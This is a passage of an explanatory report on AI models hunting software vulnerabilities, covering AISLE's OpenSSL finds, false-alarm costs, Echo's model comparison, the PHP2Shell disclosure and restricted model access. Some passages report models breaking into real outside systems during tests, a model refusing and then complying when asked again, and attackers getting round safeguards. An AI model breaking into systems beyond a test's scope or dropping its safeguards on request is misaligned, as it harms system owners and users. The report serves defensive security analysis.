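| 3.0 (2021) | 1 | High |
| 3.3 (2024) | 2 | Low |
| 3.4 (2024) | 1 | Moderate |
| 3.5 (2025) | 1 | Low |

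AISLE (2026) says that some of the flaws date back to 1998, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) repeats this. OpenSSL's list doesn't go back far enough to rule it out. But flaws of that age would have to be among the three in the top row, all of low severity, so headlines that mention a dangerous flaw and a 27-year-old one are referring to two different flaws. The most serious flaw was between four and five years old, and the moderate one had been in released versions for little more than a year.

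The high-severity flaw resembles the caption flaw in the photo library. OpenSSL copied a value from an encrypted message into a fixed-size space without checking that it fit, so a malicious message could crash a program or possibly take it over. Six of the ten low-severity flaws could at worst crash or overload a program. One of the others did not involve memory, so a sanitizer would not have detected it. A particular OpenSSL command could sign only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and report success, leaving the rest unprotected.

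"All twelve" is accurate, but it covers only the flaws that OpenSSL published that day, and nobody can tell from that release how many remain. OpenSSL had more to publish in April. AISLE also wasn't the only one finding flaws. OpenSSL credits one of the twelve jointly to a researcher called Hamza from Metadust, and Schneier relays that AISLE found thirteen of the fourteen OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 numbers.

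AISLE and OpenSSL both gave incomplete accounts of the most serious flaw. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of the German company Pengutronix reported that it also affected a related type of message, according to an update on the mailing list hosted by Openwall. OpenSSL still recommended the same versions, so its January fix had apparently covered both types of message.

The achievement is still considerable. Many people have studied OpenSSL closely, partly because so much depends on it, yet for that release nobody outside AISLE reported a vulnerability that AISLE had not also found. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, praised the quality of the reports. OpenSSL also credits AISLE's researchers with writing or helping to write five of the fixes, and AISLE says it caught six more problems before they reached a release.

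How much of this the analyser did alone is less certain. AISLE calls it autonomous but also says its research team validated all twelve findings, and OpenSSL's credits name four of the company's employees. OpenSSL could confirm that the flaws were real but couldn't see how many false leads AISLE's staff had discarded before reporting them, and AISLE hasn't published that number.

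## Cost, false alarms and overlap between models

The cost of finding and fixing AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws includes the false leads it discarded, the searches that found nothing, and the time people spent on checks and repairs. Whether models are efficient, as Wired claims, depends on that total, which companies rarely publish.

### The cost of a repaired flaw

The price of a successful run is a poor guide to the cost of finding a flaw, as Anthropic's thousand or so runs on OpenBSD showed. If each run on the photo library costs $5 and one run in 40 finds the caption flaw, finding it costs about $200 on average, and somebody also has to read whatever the other 39 runs reported.

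The full cost per repaired flaw is the total cost of every run, building the harness, checking every finding (including the false ones) and making the repairs, divided by the number of real flaws repaired. No project described here has published all of these figures, but several have published some.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, describes an agent that Joseph Thacker and a partner spent five months building to hunt for flaws in websites. Of its 126 reports, companies accepted or were still considering 77, rejected 14 and marked 35 as duplicates. But about 80% of the agent's raw findings were false, and a second agent that tried to disprove them only cut this to around 60%. Somebody presumably removed most of the remaining false findings before submission. At one point the agent spent 80% of its tokens trying to log in.

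Token counts can be a misleading guide to cost, too. Eddie Zhang tested several AI tools on a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on local hardware read the program file by file and found the flaw every time, in a review that took 120 million tokens. The local review may still have been cheaper, since running a local model again costs little more than electricity.

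Semgrep argues that a model can need ten attempts to find a flaw and still make financial sense if it costs a tenth as much to run. But ten runs would then cost the same as one run of the more expensive model, and someone would have to check ten sets of findings instead of one.

Checking a result can take longer than finding it. According to the news site Forkast, Mythos took a week and roughly $100,000 of model use to find an attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher, and researchers needed nearly a month to verify it. This case is extreme because the result was mathematical. Repairs can also take more work than they first appear to. Mierczuk and colleagues found that models' patches often left part of a flaw open.

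### Ten flaws in 10,000 functions

When few functions contain vulnerabilities, even a model with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a model catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. The maintainers would get about 510 findings, of which roughly 2% were real.

If the model costs ten cents per function, the search costs $1,000. If checking each finding takes an engineer an hour at $60, the checking costs $30,600. Finding each real flaw therefore costs about $3,160 before repair. Halving the false alarms would lower that figure by nearly half, while a free model would lower it by only 3%.

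The share of findings that are real depends on the program as well as the model:

| Search of 10,000 functions | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed functions, model only | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 flawed functions, model only | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 10 flawed functions, model and a test | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The same model looks much better on the program with more flaws. Hardened programs are especially hard to search efficiently because earlier searches have removed many of the flaws but left all the sound code. The 2% is realistic for an older model, since it matches Heelan's estimate for o3. Some models do worse than the hypothetical one. In Fort's test, three small models flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time.

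In the last row of the table, the model has to write an input for each finding, and the harness runs the program on it with a sanitizer. This removes the false alarms, because none of them causes a memory error. The row assumes that the model can write a working input for only eight of the ten real flaws, since triggering a flaw can be harder than spotting it. The maintainers get eight reports, each with a working input, instead of 510 reports without one, but they miss two real flaws.

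Companies' figures for false alarms are easy to misread because "false positive rate" can mean either the share of sound code that a model flags or the share of its findings that are wrong. For the model without a test, the first was 5% of functions and the second was 98%. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) gives a rate of about 30%, presumably the share of findings that were wrong, for the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was using Mythos and two other models. The rate dropped as the company trained the model on the systems it was searching.

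### Forescout's tests in 2025 and 2026

The security company Forescout tested models on the same tasks in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 55% of the 50 models it tested failed at basic vulnerability research, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all eight models it tested found the flaws in two short pieces of code. Four wrote a working exploit for an easy target, and two of those also wrote one for a harder target.

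The drop from 55% to zero overstates the progress, because Forescout chose the eight models from among successors to its best earlier models and models that did well on other companies' benchmarks. It also let them work as agents with tools, whereas a researcher had guided the 2025 models through a chat. Still, the DeepSeek and Qwen models in its comparison failed both vulnerability tasks in 2025, and their successors passed both.

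Forescout then gave the eight models a much harder task. It took an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, and removed some of the functions with easier flaws. Each model had five attempts to find a critical flaw that an attacker could exploit. Of the 40 attempts, five succeeded and seven missed the flaws. In the other 28, the models reported flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit.

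Claude Opus 4.6 made three of the five successful attempts. In one of them it found a flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed when they analysed the program by hand. Kimi K2.5 passed all four short tasks but produced false reports in all five attempts on OpenNDS, so success on short pieces of code does not reliably predict how many false alarms a model will raise in a whole program.

Forescout's Rik Ferguson described the models as "exceeding human capability" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). The flaw his colleagues had missed gives this some support, but being wrong in 28 of 40 reports would be a poor record for a human expert.

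A better harness filtered out most of the false alarms. Forescout ran RAPTOR, a set of Claude agents, on the latest version of OpenNDS, starting with 72 alerts. The agents rejected 66 by reasoning about the code. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of the program and rejected four. The last two, just under 3% of the original alerts, were real and previously unknown vulnerabilities. RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a plain request, which was still in that version. It missed the flaw because the tools that supplied its alerts could not follow data from one programming language into another.

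### Flaws that no sanitizer can confirm

Running the program helps much less with logic errors because, as Carlini, Lucas and colleagues note, the program keeps working. If a photo service shows a customer someone else's album, a test can catch the mistake only if somebody has specified that albums are private.

An Anthropic experiment measured how much that missing rule matters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs containing 21 known logic bugs. Given only the source code, the model found 11 bugs by reviewing the code as an agent and 8 by trying to prove informally that it was correct. Fuzzing with the model's help found none. When the researchers also supplied the rule the program had broken, review found 20 bugs, the informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found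 one.

The model therefore had much more trouble working out what the program was supposed to do than spotting where it went wrong. Newer models are better at this. Agents reviewing only the source code found one of the bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Opus 4.5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2.

The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with no penalty for wrong ones. The researchers also confirmed each success by comparing the faulty program with its repaired version, which doesn't exist for an undiscovered flaw.

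*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers properties the code should always have, then runs the code on generated inputs to look for violations. It found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas. The researchers still had to check its findings extensively by hand, presumably because a violation is only a bug if the developers meant the property to hold.

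A person who knows the software usually makes the final check on access rules and other questions about what the software is meant to do. That person usually also decides whether a real bug is a security problem. Curl's team, for example, confirmed only 11% of the OSS Scanner findings as vulnerabilities.

### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026 Echo, the supply chain security company, published a study of how far different models find the same flaws. It ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects that read data from strangers, with the same harness each time. As Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports, the models produced 446 findings. Removing repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach left 121 distinct potential issues:

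| Found by | Potential issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 83% |
| Two models | 20 | 17% |
| All three models | 1 | 1% |

Many of these potential issues may not be vulnerabilities. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 that the models had rated high or critical. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 31 kept a high rating, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had reported, and 13 did not work. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, although Echo rated it the least reliable of the three tested models at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures may therefore be real flaws.

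Agreement between the models was also weak evidence that a finding was real. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), which carries Echo's press release, reports that all three models flagged eight of the original findings, but only one of the eight survived the filtering. Echo sells a service that runs several models together, so it benefits from the conclusion that one model isn't enough.

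The searches cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, a combined cost of less than $12 for each of the 31 confirmed flaws. This excludes the cost of testing the findings, reporting them and repairing the software.

### Why the lists barely overlapped

Low overlap could mean that the code contains many more flaws than any one search can find. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. If they mark the fish from one catch and few fish in the next catch have marks, the lake probably holds many more. If Echo's models each found about the same number of issues, each found roughly 48, and any two shared about eight. Each model therefore found about a sixth of what another had found, and presumably about a sixth of all the potential issues. The total would then be roughly 300, more than twice the number Echo counted.

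This estimate assumes that every issue is equally easy to find and that the models search independently. It also counts false findings as real issues. If a quarter of the issues found by only one model were false, the estimate would fall to about 200.

The models may also look in different places or for different things. One of the flaws, which only Mythos found, could crash a program that adds files to an archive. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. Nohl's *Beyond Fable*, an SRLabs comparison of four models on two web applications, counted 53 categories of flaw. Only two categories appeared in all four models' reports. One of the models was tested on only one application, and nobody had validated the full counts.

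Researchers at the University of the Aegean and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who have no product to sell, also found differences between models. None of the 11 models in their study was reliably the best across different types of code, according to The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026).

Finally, what each search finds depends partly on luck. Echo ran each model only once per project, so it can't distinguish differences between models from differences between runs. If three identical searches each had a one-in-six chance of finding each of 300 issues, on average about 104 issues would turn up once, 21 twice and one three times. That is very close to Echo's result, but some agreement is expected because the one-in-six chance and the 300 issues come from Echo's numbers.

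Chance alone probably doesn't explain the small overlap between models. The figures from Galea Curmi and Wilde imply that a second run with the same model and harness found between about half and nine-tenths of what the first found, far more than a sixth. But their harness chose the files beforehand, which would have increased the overlap. Echo could settle much of this by running each model ten times on the same code.

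### Whether repair can exhaust the supply

Each repair achieves more when separate people often find the same flaws. If the photo library has 20 flaws and everyone keeps finding the same ones, repairing them soon leaves little to find. But repairing 20 flaws would make hardly any difference to the next searcher if the library had 2,000 and everyone found different ones.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US think tank RAND, Ablon (2017) examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws they used, which a private research group had kept to itself. Other people found and made public 0.87% of the group's secret flaws over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years.

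Ablon gives two possible reasons for such low rates. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people seldom find the same one, and fixing one adds little protection. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few people find any given one. The figures don't include flaws that another group had found and kept secret, and Ablon warns that the figures apply only to similar collections.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in a set of over 2,600 vulnerabilities. They estimated that separate parties had found the same flaw in 12.7% of cases overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The two studies measured different things, and flaws that a group keeps for its own exploits may be harder to find than those in software that many people search.

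Rediscovery may now be more common. Companies marked 28% of the reports from Thacker's agent and about 20% of Xbow's as duplicates, though bounty hunters concentrate on the same targets. Anthropic also says more flaws are being rediscovered, which seems to conflict with Echo's results.

Both can be true, because Echo compared single searches, while rediscovery depends on all the searches being run. If one search has a one-in-six chance of finding a flaw, ten independent searches have an 84% chance of finding it at least once. Twenty-five would find about 99% of such flaws, so low overlap between a few searches doesn't mean the supply of flaws is endless. Repeated searching would find the easier flaws first and miss most of the much harder ones.

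So far there is little sign that agents are running out of vulnerabilities to find. In August 2026 Anthropic described giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. PentesterLab (2026) notes that these findings overlapped surprisingly little with those of independent agents that Anthropic had assigned to particular parts of the code. Another agent, rather than a person, made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid, so some of the findings counted in that rate could be mistakes.

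A longer version of this experiment could test whether repair works. Researchers would freeze one version of a program, search it many times with several models, and have people confirm each new flaw. If confirmed discoveries became rarer with each search, those models would be running out of flaws they could find. The researchers could then repair all the confirmed flaws and search again with the next generation of models, to see how many flaws the older models had missed.

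## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that finds flaws for a program's maintainers can find the same flaws for criminals or spies. Software becomes safer if defenders find and repair most of the flaws first, but more dangerous if attackers find enough of them before the repairs reach users.

### What each side can do with the same model

The photo library's maintainers can run a model on every change before they release it, so the flaws they catch never reach users. They can ask whoever wrote the code what it is supposed to do, while someone attacking a commercial product may have only the finished program. They also have to repair each flaw only once. When users install the new version, every exploit for the old flaw stops working on their machines, including those known only to the attacker.

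But attackers need only one flaw. They can choose whichever program looks weakest and ignore the duplicate reports and harmless bugs that take up much of a maintainer's day. An attack may still be useful if it fails half the time, but users won't accept a fix that stops half their photos from opening. Attackers also benefit from the patch gap, since the flaw stays usable on each machine until its owner updates.

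Suppose the library has 20 flaws that an attacker could use, and one search with a good model has a one-in-six chance of finding each, roughly the overlap between models in Echo's study. An attacker who searches once has a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the maintainers have already repaired 18 of the flaws, that chance drops to 31%, but searching ten times raises it back to 97%.

Repairing nine-tenths of the flaws therefore makes the attacker search ten times as much. That is a serious obstacle if each search takes an expert a month, but a much smaller one if each search costs a few hundred dollars. The example somewhat understates how much the repairs help, since the two flaws the maintainers missed would probably be harder to find than the others, and the attacker would still have to write a working exploit.

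### Anthropic's forecast and a more worried one

Anthropic expects a difficult transition, then an advantage for defenders. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it wrote that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly beyond developers committed to deploying them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. It also expected the same abilities to help people repair old software and write new software with far fewer flaws.

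Fuzzing is an encouraging precedent for defenders. Attackers can fuzz programs too, but defenders now do it continuously and on a large scale through OSS-Fuzz. Getting there took many years, though, and Anthropic says only that the work of defence might take years. Anthropic's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no date, and it also gives companies a reason to buy Anthropic's models now.

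Bruce Schneier and two other security specialists, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, were more worried in October 2025. Their essay on Schneier on Security, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argues that attackers already had the advantage and that AI threatened "to tip the scales completely". The three thought defenders could no longer safely assume, as they long had, that they would have time to install a fix after a flaw became known, or that keeping the details secret would hold attackers off. They also suggested that attackers might soon look for new flaws during an attack instead of months beforehand.

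In their view, an agent can be useful to a criminal if it is better than an expert in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. If so, whether models surpass the best researchers matters less here, because an average criminal with a fairly good model could already do much more harm than before.

They overstated some of their evidence. They wrote that the teams in DARPA's final had found 54 new vulnerabilities, but the organisers had planted those flaws. They also cited Xbow's "over 1,000 new vulnerabilities", but these were reports, of which companies had fixed or accepted 433. Neither mistake affects the argument about time and secrecy.

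The essay also describes how defenders might catch up, though Schneier and his co-authors call this speculation. Researchers would first use AI to work faster, and companies would then search for flaws routinely. Later, developers would find and repair flaws automatically before release. Finally, organisations would patch other companies' software themselves instead of waiting for the vendor. That would raise the question of who is responsible if a patch breaks something.

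Both forecasts include a dangerous period. Anthropic is more confident about how it will end, but the damage attackers do in the meantime depends on whether users get fixes before attackers have working exploits. Two flaws in PHP were a test of this in October 2026.

### PHP's ten-week secret

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Researchers nicknamed the two flaws PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either one could let a stranger take over a server without a password.

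The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one vulnerability back to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing a problem from the audit, a developer noticed signs of another. The security team suspected that it might be exploitable but couldn't find a way to exploit it. Every fix they considered risked breaking other software or causing new problems, and the team made decisions by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this delay "a structural failure".

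On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began another audit through OpenAI's Patch the Planet. The programme gives open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts, according to Krazit (2026) in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the old problem would let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. OpenAI says in its *Patch the Planet* post that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw and that Wiz discovered both flaws independently.

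Sabin (2026) slightly overstated the discovery in the Axios article *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* by writing that it proved AI could uncover critical flaws that humans had missed for decades. A person had noticed the cause of one flaw two years earlier. The researchers and their models added proof that it was dangerous, which was arguably more useful because it turned a problem the team had argued about for months into its top priority.

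The repair still took ten weeks, with several people working on it full time and eventually through weekends. PHP's developers kept the repair private while Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections. A strict 30-day deadline, like the one Anthropic plans for its own reports of serious flaws, would have expired almost six weeks before the release.

By then, other people could also find the flaws. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wrote that the company found the same issue that night with a frontier model, its own harness and a very basic prompt (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Hackening*). Chainguard had the advantage of knowing there was something to find, but an attacker who heard a rumour would have the same advantage.

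Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came the next day. It is unclear whether those attackers had heard about the flaws or found them independently.

The flaws stayed secret until around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, when their CVE numbers began circulating online. PHP's developers moved the release of the fix forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, and said they might release it even earlier if details leaked or attacks began. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes their notice. They couldn't release the fix immediately because people were still packaging it. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it.

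Chainguard published software containing the fix early on Wednesday, more than six hours before the planned release. The Foundation complained that this let attackers study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

Lorenc apologised for the stress this caused but said that reports of exploitation had justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports didn't hold up. The early release made Chainguard's customers safer for a few hours but probably made everyone else less safe. The attempts on 17 October give Lorenc's argument some support, though they don't show that any attack succeeded.

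As a precaution, Wikipedia suspended some services, the forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. PHP's developers released a fix on Wednesday, and people around the world rushed to install it.

The Internet Archive, a digital library that was still using older versions of PHP, briefly went offline. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that its staff used Claude to write fixes for those versions and ran models on their own machines to simulate attacks. This was an early example of the last stage in Schneier's essay, in which an organisation fixes a vendor's software without waiting for the vendor to do so.

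### What attackers did with the flaws

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. But German and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), and the head of the Dutch cyber agency had seen no sign of active misuse. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

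The flaws were hard to exploit, but a researcher at the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. Trail of Bits also had one, which it kept private. The company's chief executive said the exploit worked against ordinary server configurations, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Some early reports of successful attacks were wrong. On 23 October Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, and two days later it withdrew the claim. The first good evidence came from Perplexity, an AI search company that had set up decoy servers to attract attackers. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that an attacker ran code on them. Perplexity had made the decoys easy to attack, so the attack showed that exploitation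 was possible but not that it would work reliably elsewhere.

The most serious case so far involved firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. The security company Dream says that an attacker, probably Chinese, identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed these to 240 targets, and broke into 24. Two of those appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, notes that most of the attacks happened on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix came out.

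Dream sells security services, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on its report. But Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at another company who had been tracking the attacks closely, thought the description fitted a known group. The attacker had written an exploit for that kind of firewall and combined it with a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. Dream also found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, although Greig doesn't report what for.

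Owners of such devices usually have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update. Websites can also be slow to get fixes. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), one of the Foundation's security engineers explains why a PHP fix takes longer to reach a server than a browser update takes to reach its users.

A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) used versions that PHP's developers no longer fix. Only 85,000 had one of the latest releases available before the emergency. The scan counted visible installations without confirming that they were vulnerable. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

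*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including a gap in the October repair. The Foundation says that a person works on every patch, so incomplete repairs are not unique to models.

On balance, the first weeks went better for defenders than most had feared. Researchers working with the developers proved the flaws were dangerous before any known successful attack, and mass exploitation had not happened by late October. It is unclear how much of this was due to the rushed updates and how much to the flaws being hard to exploit. The same leak could have led to a much worse outcome if the two flaws had been easier to exploit. Attackers still have months or years to use these two on machines that nobody updates.

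### Exploited flaws in 2026

One case can't show whether attacks are becoming more common overall. Loupia's November article for Clubic reports that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws more than doubled.

Although the share of recorded flaws that were exploited held steady, the number exploited roughly doubled. The more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November imply about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 for the whole of 2025. If the extra flaws had mostly been trivial ones that no attacker wanted, the share should have dropped to around 0.7%. Either the new flaws are about as useful to attackers as the old ones were, or attackers are exploiting more of the flaws available to them.

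These figures are rough. They cover only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers may not exploit some of this year's flaws until next year, which would raise the share. They also don't measure damage, because a flaw used against one firewall counts as much as one used against a million websites. The increase could have causes other than AI, such as better detection of attacks.

Google provided more direct evidence in May 2026, when it reported that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. However, a model can help write an exploit for a flaw that a person found, so the case is stronger evidence that criminals use AI to develop exploits than that their models find flaws on their own.

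A better test would compare when attackers first used each flaw successfully, when its repair came out, and when half of the affected machines had installed the repair. If defenders are gaining, attackers should succeed before the repair less often, and fewer machines should still be exposed at the first successful attack. For PHP, the first confirmed successes came within days of the repair, when many machines were presumably still exposed.

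### A reporter's first vulnerability

Finding a flaw in less hardened software now takes very little skill. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for a popular website-building system. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin. The search, testing and report took six hours. An outside company confirmed the flaw within a day of receiving the report, and it now has a CVE.

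Otto avoided heavily studied software such as Linux, so his result is no evidence about hardened programs. It is also poor evidence that the models can work on their own, because he worked through the task with their guidance. There is also a selection effect, since a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have had much less to write about. Otto also writes about security for a living and knew which kinds of software attackers had targeted before.

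Even so, the result favours attackers in one respect. Large companies can already afford experts, so cheap help matters less to them than to beginners. Small teams develop many plugins, and anyone can repeat Otto's experiment on thousands of them. He points out that some who do so will be curious or paid to help, and others will mean harm. The plugin's developers could have run the same free models first if they had thought to do it.

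### Giving defenders the models first

AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their most capable models. Some of Project Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. On 6 October 2026 the company expanded a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which will absorb Glasswing's members. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. Those who qualify can use models such as Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer of the automatic filters that block risky requests. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber and the restricted models it offers through Patch the Planet.

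PHP is probably the best public example of what such access can achieve. Calif's researcher had a strong model and a reason to study PHP, and the developers had ten weeks to work on a fix before the public knew. But that time was useful only because the people with access were in contact with the people who could fix the code. The same model would have done little for a hospital that runs an old PHP website.

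Restrictions can also hinder defenders, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. In 2026, models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI models did this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight model because US models' safeguards had blocked some of its work.

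Early access gives defenders a head start that lasts, at most, until a comparable open-weight model appears. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, tried to measure that time in mid-2026. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 separate security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on its practice networks. It then looked for the closed model that each open-weight model had matched:

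| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the results from the networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again.

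The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker who has to search ten times as often because defenders have fixed most flaws could therefore offset the extra cost by switching to a cheaper model, if that model could still find the remaining flaws.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had measured and open-weight developers may not repeat them as quickly. But attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can steal a verified user's account or get around a closed model's safeguards.

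Many repairs take much longer than seven months. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Early access probably helps companies like Google and Mozilla most, because they can find a flaw in their own browser, fix it and send the update straight to users. It helps much less for people who rely on volunteer projects with long queues, or on old devices that manufacturers no longer update.
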